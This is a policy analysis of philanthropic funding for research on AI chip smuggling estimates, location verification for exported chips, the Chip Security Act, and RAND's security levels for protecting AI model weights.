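Open Philanthropy first funded small CNAS projects on the dangers of military technology, then expanded its support to a multi-year programme that includes research on AI chips. The programme's best-documented finding is an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 controlled AI chips into China in 2024. Later prosecutions support the claim that smuggling was extensive but do not confirm the number.

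### From single projects to a programme

In August 2017 a grant allowed Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for national security officials on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy gave another $400,352 in September 2018 so that Danzig could take these ideas to officials in the United States and abroad (*Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*). Smaller grants, which like Danzig's did not mention chips, paid for planning, Paul Scharre's projects and a working group on military AI. Open Philanthropy wanted the working group to include Russian and Chinese experts.

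The three-year grants of 2022 and 2025 were much larger and covered AI policy in general. Compute governance is one of five subjects in CNAS's AI Safety & Stability Project, alongside catastrophic AI failures, the Pentagon's testing of AI, and Chinese and Russian decision-making. Scharre, now CNAS's director of studies, commented on drafts of both 2025 reports described below.

CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives its fiscal 2023 operating budget as $13.6 million. The 2022 grant, at about $1.7 million a year, equaled an eighth of that. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* lists CNAS's 2024 revenue as $14.1 million, and each year of the 2025 grant equals a fifth of that.

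### Other donors and the rules on independence

CNAS also takes money from companies with a direct interest in chip policy. CNAS reports that in the year to September 2024, Nvidia, Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Intel gave at least $50,000. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, all large buyers of Nvidia's chips, gave at least $1.45 million between them, close to Open Philanthropy's yearly contribution. Georgetown's CSET, which Open Philanthropy funds, gave at least $100,000, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached CNAS indirectly.

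Defence companies are the other large group of donors. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) counts $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors to CNAS in 2024, the second-highest figure among think tanks that disclose their donors. The Quincy Institute opposes most American military intervention and argues that such money discourages criticism of the donors.

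CNAS promises to spend money as the donor wishes but keeps sole editorial control over its research, and a letter makes each gift conditional on this control. Under these rules, a donor can pay for a study of chip smuggling but can't choose its findings. CNAS does not lobby. It publishes a list of donors every year and occasionally makes an exception for anonymous gifts, but only from individuals.

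Companies can also pay CNAS for access. A corporate partner is offered two private briefings with the centre's experts for $35,000 a year, or six for $125,000 or more. At the higher level, the partner may also nominate an executive to the Board of Advisors, which has no formal power over the centre.

*American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021), an opinion article in the Quincy Institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, asked whether CNAS publishes reports that promote its donors' interests. The smuggling research is a poor example in Nvidia's case, because it calls for costly new obligations on Nvidia and its distributors. It is less clear whether the research serves the cloud companies' interests. Stricter enforcement could leave more chips for American buyers, and the 2025 smuggling paper suggests that Nvidia could redirect risky sales to domestic customers.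 The paper also fits the interests of Open Philanthropy, which favours tracking chips, because it treats chip controls as worth enforcing. Its acknowledgements name Open Philanthropy and link to the full list of donors.

### The 2023 forecast

Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of CNAS first estimated smuggling when there was little of it to observe. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), they guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. They expected thousands to tens of thousands a year if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort. Their simulation results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips.

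They proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample. Suppose that smugglers have taken 10,000 chips out of a million. Each random check then has a 1% chance of picking a chip that its registered owner can't produce. The chance of finding nothing wrong in 229 checks is:

0.99^229 ≈ 0.10

If 229 inspections found nothing wrong, that would give 90% confidence that smuggling had not reached that scale. Repeating them every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or about 5,000 if ten million chips had been exported. Owners could post the chips to a US government office for checking. A full programme would cost an estimated $10 million to $12 million a year.

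By 2025, CNAS researchers had lost confidence in manual inspection because smugglers had learned to fool it. In one case reported by The Information, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped it set up a shell company with a website, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips for as long as Nvidia's inspectors might visit. The chips went to China some weeks later.

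### How the estimate of 140,000 was built

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) draws on press investigations and the authors' own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 57 listings for servers containing controlled chips and 75 for single chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, close to the 100,000 the paper reports. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake and that the data are unreliable.

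Their main estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a calculation thousands of times with different values drawn from a plausible range for each uncertain input. It models two smuggling routes:

- **Small vendors.** Between 38 and 150 vendors each sell an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month in China, which they obtain through foreign resellers and shell companies.
- **Cloud companies.** Between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them.

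The authors gave a 75% chance that only the vendor route was in major use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The vendor route therefore drives the result. Taking the geometric mean of each range, a suitable midpoint when the ends are so far apart, gives:

75 vendors × 130 chips a month × 12 months ≈ 117,000 chips

The cloud route helps raise the median to about 140,000. The paper's estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which would have supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

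The sales volume per vendor is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist took the press reports to suggest an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, the bottom of the range they used. At that average, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist included higher figures because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because large smugglers may avoid attention. That is reasonable, but most of the 140,000 therefore comes from a judgement about sales that nobody observed.

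The report describes its result as an extrapolation from known cases and concedes that it examined how smuggling could succeed more than how it could fail. One passage says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, while another says this is only more likely than not. The second wording fits the model better.

### What prosecutors have alleged since

In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against several people linked to Supermicro, an American maker of servers built around Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, or roughly 80,000 chips, to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment states that $510 million of it reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges, without giving a total, that most of the servers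 the front company ordered for the defendants went there. Nine months before the charges were announced, Grunewald and Fist, citing press reports, had named Supermicro's servers as a common item in the smuggling trade. Supermicro responded to such reports by saying that it follows all US export requirements.

A second large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia staff could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

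These cases support the general claim that smugglers moved chips by the tens of thousands. They are a weak test of the 2024 figure, because much of the equipment is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came out only that December. They also suggest that the largest flows go through corporate fronts that place big orders. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, whereas the 2025 model gave most of its weight to small vendors.

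Few of the allegations have been tested in court. One exception is a plea deal in the Hao Global case, which covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, little more than 1% of the CNAS estimate. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes further federal cases as very likely, and these may produce more evidence.

### Several estimates from one source

Several reports seem to confirm the CNAS figure, but most of them share authors or assumptions.

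| Estimate | Year covered | Median | Range | Connection to Grunewald and Fist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Their own |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 chips | 123,000 to 388,000 | Projects their 2024 figure forward |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 | Uses their vendor figures in half of its model |
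| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 | Same |

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), an IAPS report, came out three weeks before the first CNAS paper. IAPS acknowledges in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that the CNAS paper builds on that report. IAPS also collaborated on the 2025 paper. By then, Fist was an adjunct fellow at CNAS and had a senior post at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. Three institutions can therefore appear to agree when the same two people did the work. The funder also supported both CNAS and IAPS.

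The other half of Epoch AI's estimate is a better check. It uses indictments and press reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. Its median for 2024 and 2025 combined is 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 from the half that follows CNAS. But the result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion. Grunewald and Fist also commented on a draft.

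CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* studies smugglers' tactics and similarly concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several methods. It recommends certifying chip distributors and requiring the use of approved shipping firms.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls. Nvidia has also said that it insists its partners "strictly adhere" to export rules and that illicit trade would burden its business.

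The campaigners reply that smugglers took more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, a figure that comes from the Financial Times. The Hao Global plea deal also contradicts Huang's claim if he meant it literally. Nvidia has a stronger case if its complaint is that nobody has verified the large totals.

Grunewald and Fist accept that Nvidia has reasons to prevent smuggling, since a scandal could lead BIS to ban sales to more countries. But they argue that the law gives exporters little reason to look closely for it, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. They add that Singapore supplied 18% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, more than they think demand from the region's own AI companies could explain. That is suggestive at best, because revenue booked in Singapore may come from chips shipped elsewhere.

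### Exporting chips as a strategy

A month after the smuggling paper, CNAS published *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), also funded by Open Philanthropy. In it, Janet Egan, a former Australian government official, argued that the United States had relied too much on restricting exports. She expected broad limits to push friendly countries towards other suppliers and encourage China to build its own supply chain.

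Egan proposed keeping the most powerful computing clusters in the United States and its closest allies while offering partners enough compute for less advanced uses. The report names six priority countries: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom. It relies on policy analysis and existing research on computing trends, including an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months. By that estimate, partners with modest clusters would soon be able to train models as good as today's best, so the American advantage would depend on staying ahead.

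The two reports are in tension because smugglers usually buy through third countries, and Egan supports partnerships that would send more chips abroad. The planned agreement with the Emirates alone would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, more than three times the estimated number smuggled in 2024. Egan proposes attaching security conditions to such deals and strengthening enforcement, but this depends on the kind of monitoring that Grunewald and Fist found lacking.

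The report also shows how much the reasoning in funded research can differ from the funder's. Open Philanthropy supported CNAS because of potential risks from advanced AI, but Egan's main argument is about keeping America ahead of China. Selling more chips and cloud services abroad would also suit several of CNAS's corporate donors.

### Links to Congress

Grunewald and Fist mention several connections between their proposals and Congress, but none is a case of a lawmaker citing CNAS:

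- **Tracking exports.** Senator Mitt Romney raised an idea similar to their reporting requirement at a hearing in April 2024, six months after CNAS had proposed a chip registry. BIS already had comparable rules for some high-performance computers, so Romney could have found the idea elsewhere. The 2025 paper includes draft regulatory text under which owners would report transfers of more than 100 controlled chips.
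- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** Senator Mike Rounds announced a bill in April 2025, two months before the paper endorsed the policy. The 2023 paper had not recommended it.
- **Location checks.** Members of both chambers introduced legislation in May 2025, also before the paper, although CNAS had explored controls built into chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024).
- **Money for BIS.** CNAS asked for about $57 million more in 2023. The White House later requested an increase of $122 million, and the 2025 paper urged Congress to approve it.

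The evidence for the registry and the BIS budget is of the first grade, because CNAS published its proposals before officials took up similar ones. The 2025 paper's whistleblower proposal came after Congress had already taken up the issue.

CNAS has had better access to the executive branch. Responsible Statecraft counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the Biden administration by February 2021, more than a year before Open Philanthropy's first large grant. So CNAS already had the connections a funder might hope to gain by supporting it. But those connections depend on who is in office, and InfluenceWatch reports that in 2026 the Pentagon announced limits on its ties with CNAS and several other think tanks.

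## How could a chip prove where it is, and how did the idea become a bill?

A chip can prove it is near a trusted server by responding to a coded message sooner than a more distant chip could. CNAS and IAPS, which both receive philanthropic funding, published work on such checks in 2024. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks for exported AI chips. Later versions of the bill also accept on-site audits, which CNAS researchers had stopped trusting.

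### Timing a chip's reply

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues against relying on satellite navigation, because a chip inside a data centre may not receive the signal and researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Methods that use internet addresses or nearby wifi networks are also easy to fool.

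IAPS prefers to time a message, because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip holds, and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
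4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be farther away than the result.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through a vacuum and about 200 km through a standard fibre-optic cable. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

5 × 300 = 1,500 km at the speed of light in a vacuum

5 × 200 = 1,000 km through fibre

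The chip is usually much closer than this, because signing takes time and internet traffic rarely follows a straight line. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little about where it is.

IAPS gives the example of a chip in a server in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it, which puts the chip within 933 km of Tokyo and rules out China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 km. The longer delay doesn't show that the chip is in Shanghai, but it no longer rules out China, so investigators have a reason to ask questions.

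The result depends on which speed the regulator assumes. At the vacuum speed, the limit for the Tokyo chip would be 1,400 km, slightly more than the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, so even an honest owner could not prove the chip was outside China. The fibre speed avoids this problem, but a smuggler with a fast radio or laser link could in theory exceed it. IAPS thinks this would take a lot of effort and might not work.

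After experiments with real message times, IAPS suggests that a test assuming the vacuum speed of light might wrongly fail legitimate chips more than half the time. *AI Compute Governance* reports a separate trial of the method and also identifies frequent false alarms as a possible problem. If smugglers held 10,000 of a million exported chips, and all of those failed the test along with half of the legitimate chips, investigators would face 505,000 failures, of which only about one in 50 involved a smuggled chip. Placing servers closer to the data centres would reduce false alarms.

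### Keys, servers and other weak points

A fast reply doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre would pass every check. The method also works badly near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, too close for most timing methods to distinguish the two. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, it sends no reply, but the missing reply helps only if someone investigates.

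The secrecy of the key matters most. A smuggler could put a computer in Tokyo that passes the server's question on to a chip in Shanghai, but the extra distance would detectably delay the reply. If the smuggler had extracted the chip's key, however, the computer in Tokyo could answer by itself, and the chip could be anywhere. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of chips.

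Nvidia's chips already contain security modules that could probably hold the keys, and IAPS expects the check to require only a firmware update. Longview Philanthropy describes an early prototype that has a significant gap because it relies on the server's ordinary processor, which the chip's owner may control. Longview wanted developers to make the AI chip sign the reply directly.

The landmark servers need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 km. Servers inside China would give more precise readings but would be easier for the Chinese government to seize or hack. Smugglers could also lease private fibre lines, which are faster than the public internet. That could defeat a system calibrated to ordinary internet delays. Standard glass cables can't exceed a limit based on the speed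 of light in glass fibre, but hollow-core cables could, because they carry light at close to its vacuum speed.

The servers would be cheap. IAPS expects several dozen to cover the world, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, in line with IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million for the whole system. These figures exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail the location check.

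### Licences, usage limits and sealed enclosures

Location checks only report a problem, while more ambitious designs would make the chip enforce a rule itself. Some consumer devices already do this. Longview points out that iPhones are built to block apps from outside Apple's store and that Nvidia has limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses both location checks and operating licences. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND explored a version of these licences called offline licensing. A chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, signed with the issuer's cryptographic key. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that failed a location check.

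A licence could expire after a set amount of use as well as after a set time. For example, a licence for 10^21 operations would last about 29 days on an H100 running continuously at 40% of its maximum speed, so a smuggled chip would slow down or stop within about a month. A developer would need 100,000 such licences to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the issuer would learn of the training run before it finished.

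Licensing requires more secure hardware than location checks do, because a chip's owner has more to gain from defeating the license. The chip must store a key that its owner can't overwrite, and it must not start if its software has been altered. Longview wanted specialists to test whether chips such as the H100 meet these conditions. It was particularly interested in flaws that no software update could fix, since a manufacturer could correct those only in its next generation of chips.

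Other designs limit how buyers can combine chips. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets and restricting how fast they exchange data. If chips could exchange data quickly only within their own set, a buyer couldn't easily turn many small purchases into one large training cluster. But an honest customer who wanted to expand or rearrange a data centre would face the same restriction.

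Workload verification would check what the chips are doing. The owner declares which computations ran, and a verifier compares the declaration with evidence that the owner can't alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect such evidence, but it does not cover which computations to allow or how to find chips the owner never declared. Verifiers would so still need records of who owns which chips. They would also need a way to check the work without learning a company's trade secrets or its customers' data.

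The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which a group of 2025 papers set out. A secure processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and could enforce many kinds of rules. It might verify that nobody had interfered with a training run, or that a buyer abroad was not using the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors could trigger deletion of the keys stored inside.

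FlexHEGs would keep most information inside the enclosure, which partly addresses the privacy objection. But the design would take many person-years to build, and engineers would still have to cool and repair the sealed chips. The flexibility is also a political weakness, because a device that can enforce new rules after its sale gives whoever writes those rules lasting power over its buyer. Longview warned that fear of hidden back doors could significantly hinder trust in any of these designs.

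### The Chip Security Act

Before Congress took up the idea of timed signals, the US government had suggested in its export rules that data-centre operators could show compliance with "ping times to nearby secure servers", according to Longview.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, wanted to go further. In Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*, he described a plan for two sets of rules, one to track exported chips and one to stop them from starting up without a proper licence. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

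Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later with Foster and six other members. Cotton's bill had ten cosponsors by February 2026, four of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had approved the House version (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

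By then the bill required much less. The table compares Cotton's text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the committee's version, which Rehman quotes and describes.

| Subject | Senate text, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies their location | A mechanism that helps to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them |
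| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | On-site audits, timed signals or other methods, as Commerce chooses |
| Reports to BIS | Exporters report credible signs of diversion or tampering, within 180 days | Commerce has a year to require reports when a check fails |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| If the study supports them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

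Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delays. If so, the pressure took effect within ten weeks of Cotton's bill, because U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, already contains both concessions, the one-year deadline and the choice of methods.

The May 2025 text also directed Commerce to study workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June, omits both, along with Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. It adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch (which disables a chip remotely), geofencing (which limits where a chip works) or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

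The June text also gives Commerce more ways to avoid strict rules. Commerce would first report to Congress on which mechanisms are effective and affordable, then require them only to the extent its own recommendations supported. It could choose whether to make companies report failed checks, which the March text required it to do. It could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

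Audits and timed signals fail in different ways. An audit shows only that the chips were present on one day, and Grunewald and Fist had described a smuggling operation that kept its chips in Malaysia just until the inspection was over. A timed signal can repeat the check every day, but it fails if someone has stolen the chip's key. An inspector could catch this by finding a computer in Tokyo responding in place of the missing chip. Using both methods would be stronger than using either alone, but the bill doesn't require Commerce to use both.

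### Back doors and feasibility

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly argued that building back doors or kill switches into chips would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to location checks, on the grounds that they could expose the systems that rely on the chips.

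Supporters reply that the bill requires much less than its opponents suggest. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill requires only a reliable way to verify that chips reach their intended customers, not GPS tracking, geofencing or a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a software update to Nvidia's existing systems would add no hardware vulnerabilities.

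The supporters are right about how the June text treats kill switches, and a server that measures delays doesn't need the power to shut down the chip. The security objection to location checks is weaker but still has some force, because any new software that handles secret keys and answers outside requests can contain mistakes. The size of the risk depends on the design, which Commerce has not yet chosen.

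Foreign customers may worry anyway. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, linked the bill to reports of US government trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro products. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. Its particular concern was workload verification, which the June text no longer mentions. But a rival's advertising could cost Nvidia sales even if it described the final law inaccurately.

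The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had already announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It helps customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. According to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*, the software uses Nvidia's servers and would come first to the company's Blackwell chips.

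Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can estimate a chip's location when the customer cooperates, but not when the customer wants to deceive it. A smuggler has no reason to run the software voluntarily. Nvidia confirmed the location feature to Reuters but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's safeguards. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster cosponsors the bill and has an interest in presenting it as practical, so his account alone is limited evidence.

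It does fit Nvidia's other conduct, however. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes exist on H100s. Basic checks therefore look feasible, but it is still uncertain whether they would withstand a well-funded smuggler on hundreds of thousands of chips. The industry association's word "untested" is easier to defend than "infeasible".

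### Did funded research supply the idea?

CNAS and IAPS were both receiving money from Open Philanthropy when they published on location checks for AI chips, more than four months before Cotton introduced his bill. The evidence linking their work to particular grants is weaker. IAPS's acknowledgements list no funder, although its 2024 grants covered the whole organisation.

Neither group invented the technique. IAPS drew on more than a decade of research into whether cloud companies were secretly moving customers' data abroad. It applied that work to AI chips, compared the methods, estimated the cost and showed how a small network of servers could help enforce export controls. Lawmakers could use this advice more easily than papers on cloud storage.

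There are some weak signs of the second grade. Cotton's original text called for location verification without specifying a method. The July 2025 draft named "ping-based location verification" through a "landmark server", the same method and term that IAPS used in its recommendation. But the term also appears in the older research, so any technical adviser could have suggested it. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, much like the registry CNAS had proposed in 2023, but tracking controlled goods is not a new idea.

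No document or statement by a sponsor shows that the drafters relied on either group's papers, and there is no evidence of the third grade, which would show that staff from a funded group helped write the bill. CSET's detailed report on location checks came too late to have inspired the bill. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduced that report at the end of October 2026, almost 18 months after Cotton's bill.

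Congress might well have produced a similar bill without the funded research. Press reports of smuggling had given lawmakers a reason to act, and Foster knew enough about chip design to judge the technology himself. The papers more plausibly influenced which method lawmakers chose than whether they legislated. Even that influence may not last, because Commerce could implement the June text without timed signals.

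## What did the research on protecting model weights recommend, and who adopted it?

RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights recommended eight urgent measures to leading AI developers and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use these levels in their safety policies. Each company recommends a level for the most dangerous models, but neither has promised to reach it regardless of what competitors do. No outside body appears to have published a test of whether either company meets the level it recommends.

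### How RAND built its five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had worked for such companies in the past. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

Sella Nevo and five co-authors sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. They then listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, eavesdropping and break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real targets. With the experts' help, the authors scored how likely each group was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company. They assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers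 had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it was meant to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Tightly controlled access, an insider-threat programme |
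| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, secrecy rules like those for top-secret intelligence |

Eight of the 38 attacks were realistic only for the state hackers in levels 4 and 5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

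The scores are rough consensus estimates from experts. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND considered most of its eight priority measures feasible within about a year, and found that leading developers had not yet fully implemented them:

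- write a security plan that covers every relevant kind of attacker;
- keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- make the software that staff use to run models harder to copy weights through;
- set up a programme against insider threats;
- use several layers of defence, in case one fails;
- hire outside experts to simulate realistic attacks;
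- adopt confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them.

RAND described confidential computing as harder than the other seven, though the experts strongly supported it.

### From level 3 to level 5

A hypothetical developer at level 3 serves a chatbot from ordinary data centres. It keeps the weights on dedicated machines, requires several people to approve sensitive access and has two independent layers of security.

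The levels are cumulative, so to reach level 5 the developer must first meet level 4. For level 4, it must use hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, have the source code of its devices audited, and hire security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies. For level 5, it must also move the weights to a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve users. It must supervise everyone who enters and either buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own.

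The number of independent security layers rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chances of getting through all of them would be:

two layers: 0.5^2 = 25%

four layers: 0.5^4 ≈ 6%

eight layers: 0.5^8 ≈ 0.4%

These figures assume the layers fail independently. An administrator who controlled four of the eight could bypass those four at once, which would raise the last figure to 6%.

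Limits on outgoing data show why the higher levels affect the business as well as the security team. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. The time needed to copy them depends on the speed of the link:

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^9 bytes a second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

10^12 bytes ÷ 10^5 bytes a second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The slower link would give the developer almost four months to notice the theft. But it could carry only about 17,000 English words a second, enough to send 1,700 users ten words a second each. A popular chatbot would need many such links, and a thief who controlled several could copy the file faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, with some calling them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate users and others considering them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

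RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that developing the necessary defences might take five years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, explain much of the delay. They lead a task force on level 5, and their draft standard concentrates on work that developers must start years ahead:

- **Buildings.** Developers need sites built to an adapted version of the US standard for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks. Weights could leave such a building in bulk only on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.
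- **Chips.** On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protections depend on the host computer's processor, so an attacker who controls the host may get around them. Chipmakers need years to add security features, and developers must ask for them while a chip is still at the design stage.
- **Staff.** The most trusted employees would need interviews, checks with people who know them, and close monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

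### Who paid for the study?

RAND's acknowledgements attribute the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" and name no donor. Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND paid partly for a research fund that could have covered the study, but its page on the larger gift does not mention the study.

The study has other links to the funder. RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Dan Lahav, a co-author, worked at Pattern Labs, which Open Philanthropy also funded. These links make it plausible that Open Philanthropy paid for some of the work, but the documents do not prove it.

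### Which companies and governments use the levels?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025. These policies typically include security measures, but a company can promise such measures without using RAND's levels or meeting any of them.

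Google DeepMind (2025) first recommended security levels for its models' abilities in February 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. The framework doesn't recommend level 5 for any ability.

According to a footnote, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the concrete measures that RAND lists. This is a legitimate use of the study, since RAND had warned that its lists were not a complete standard, but claims to have reached a level become harder to check.

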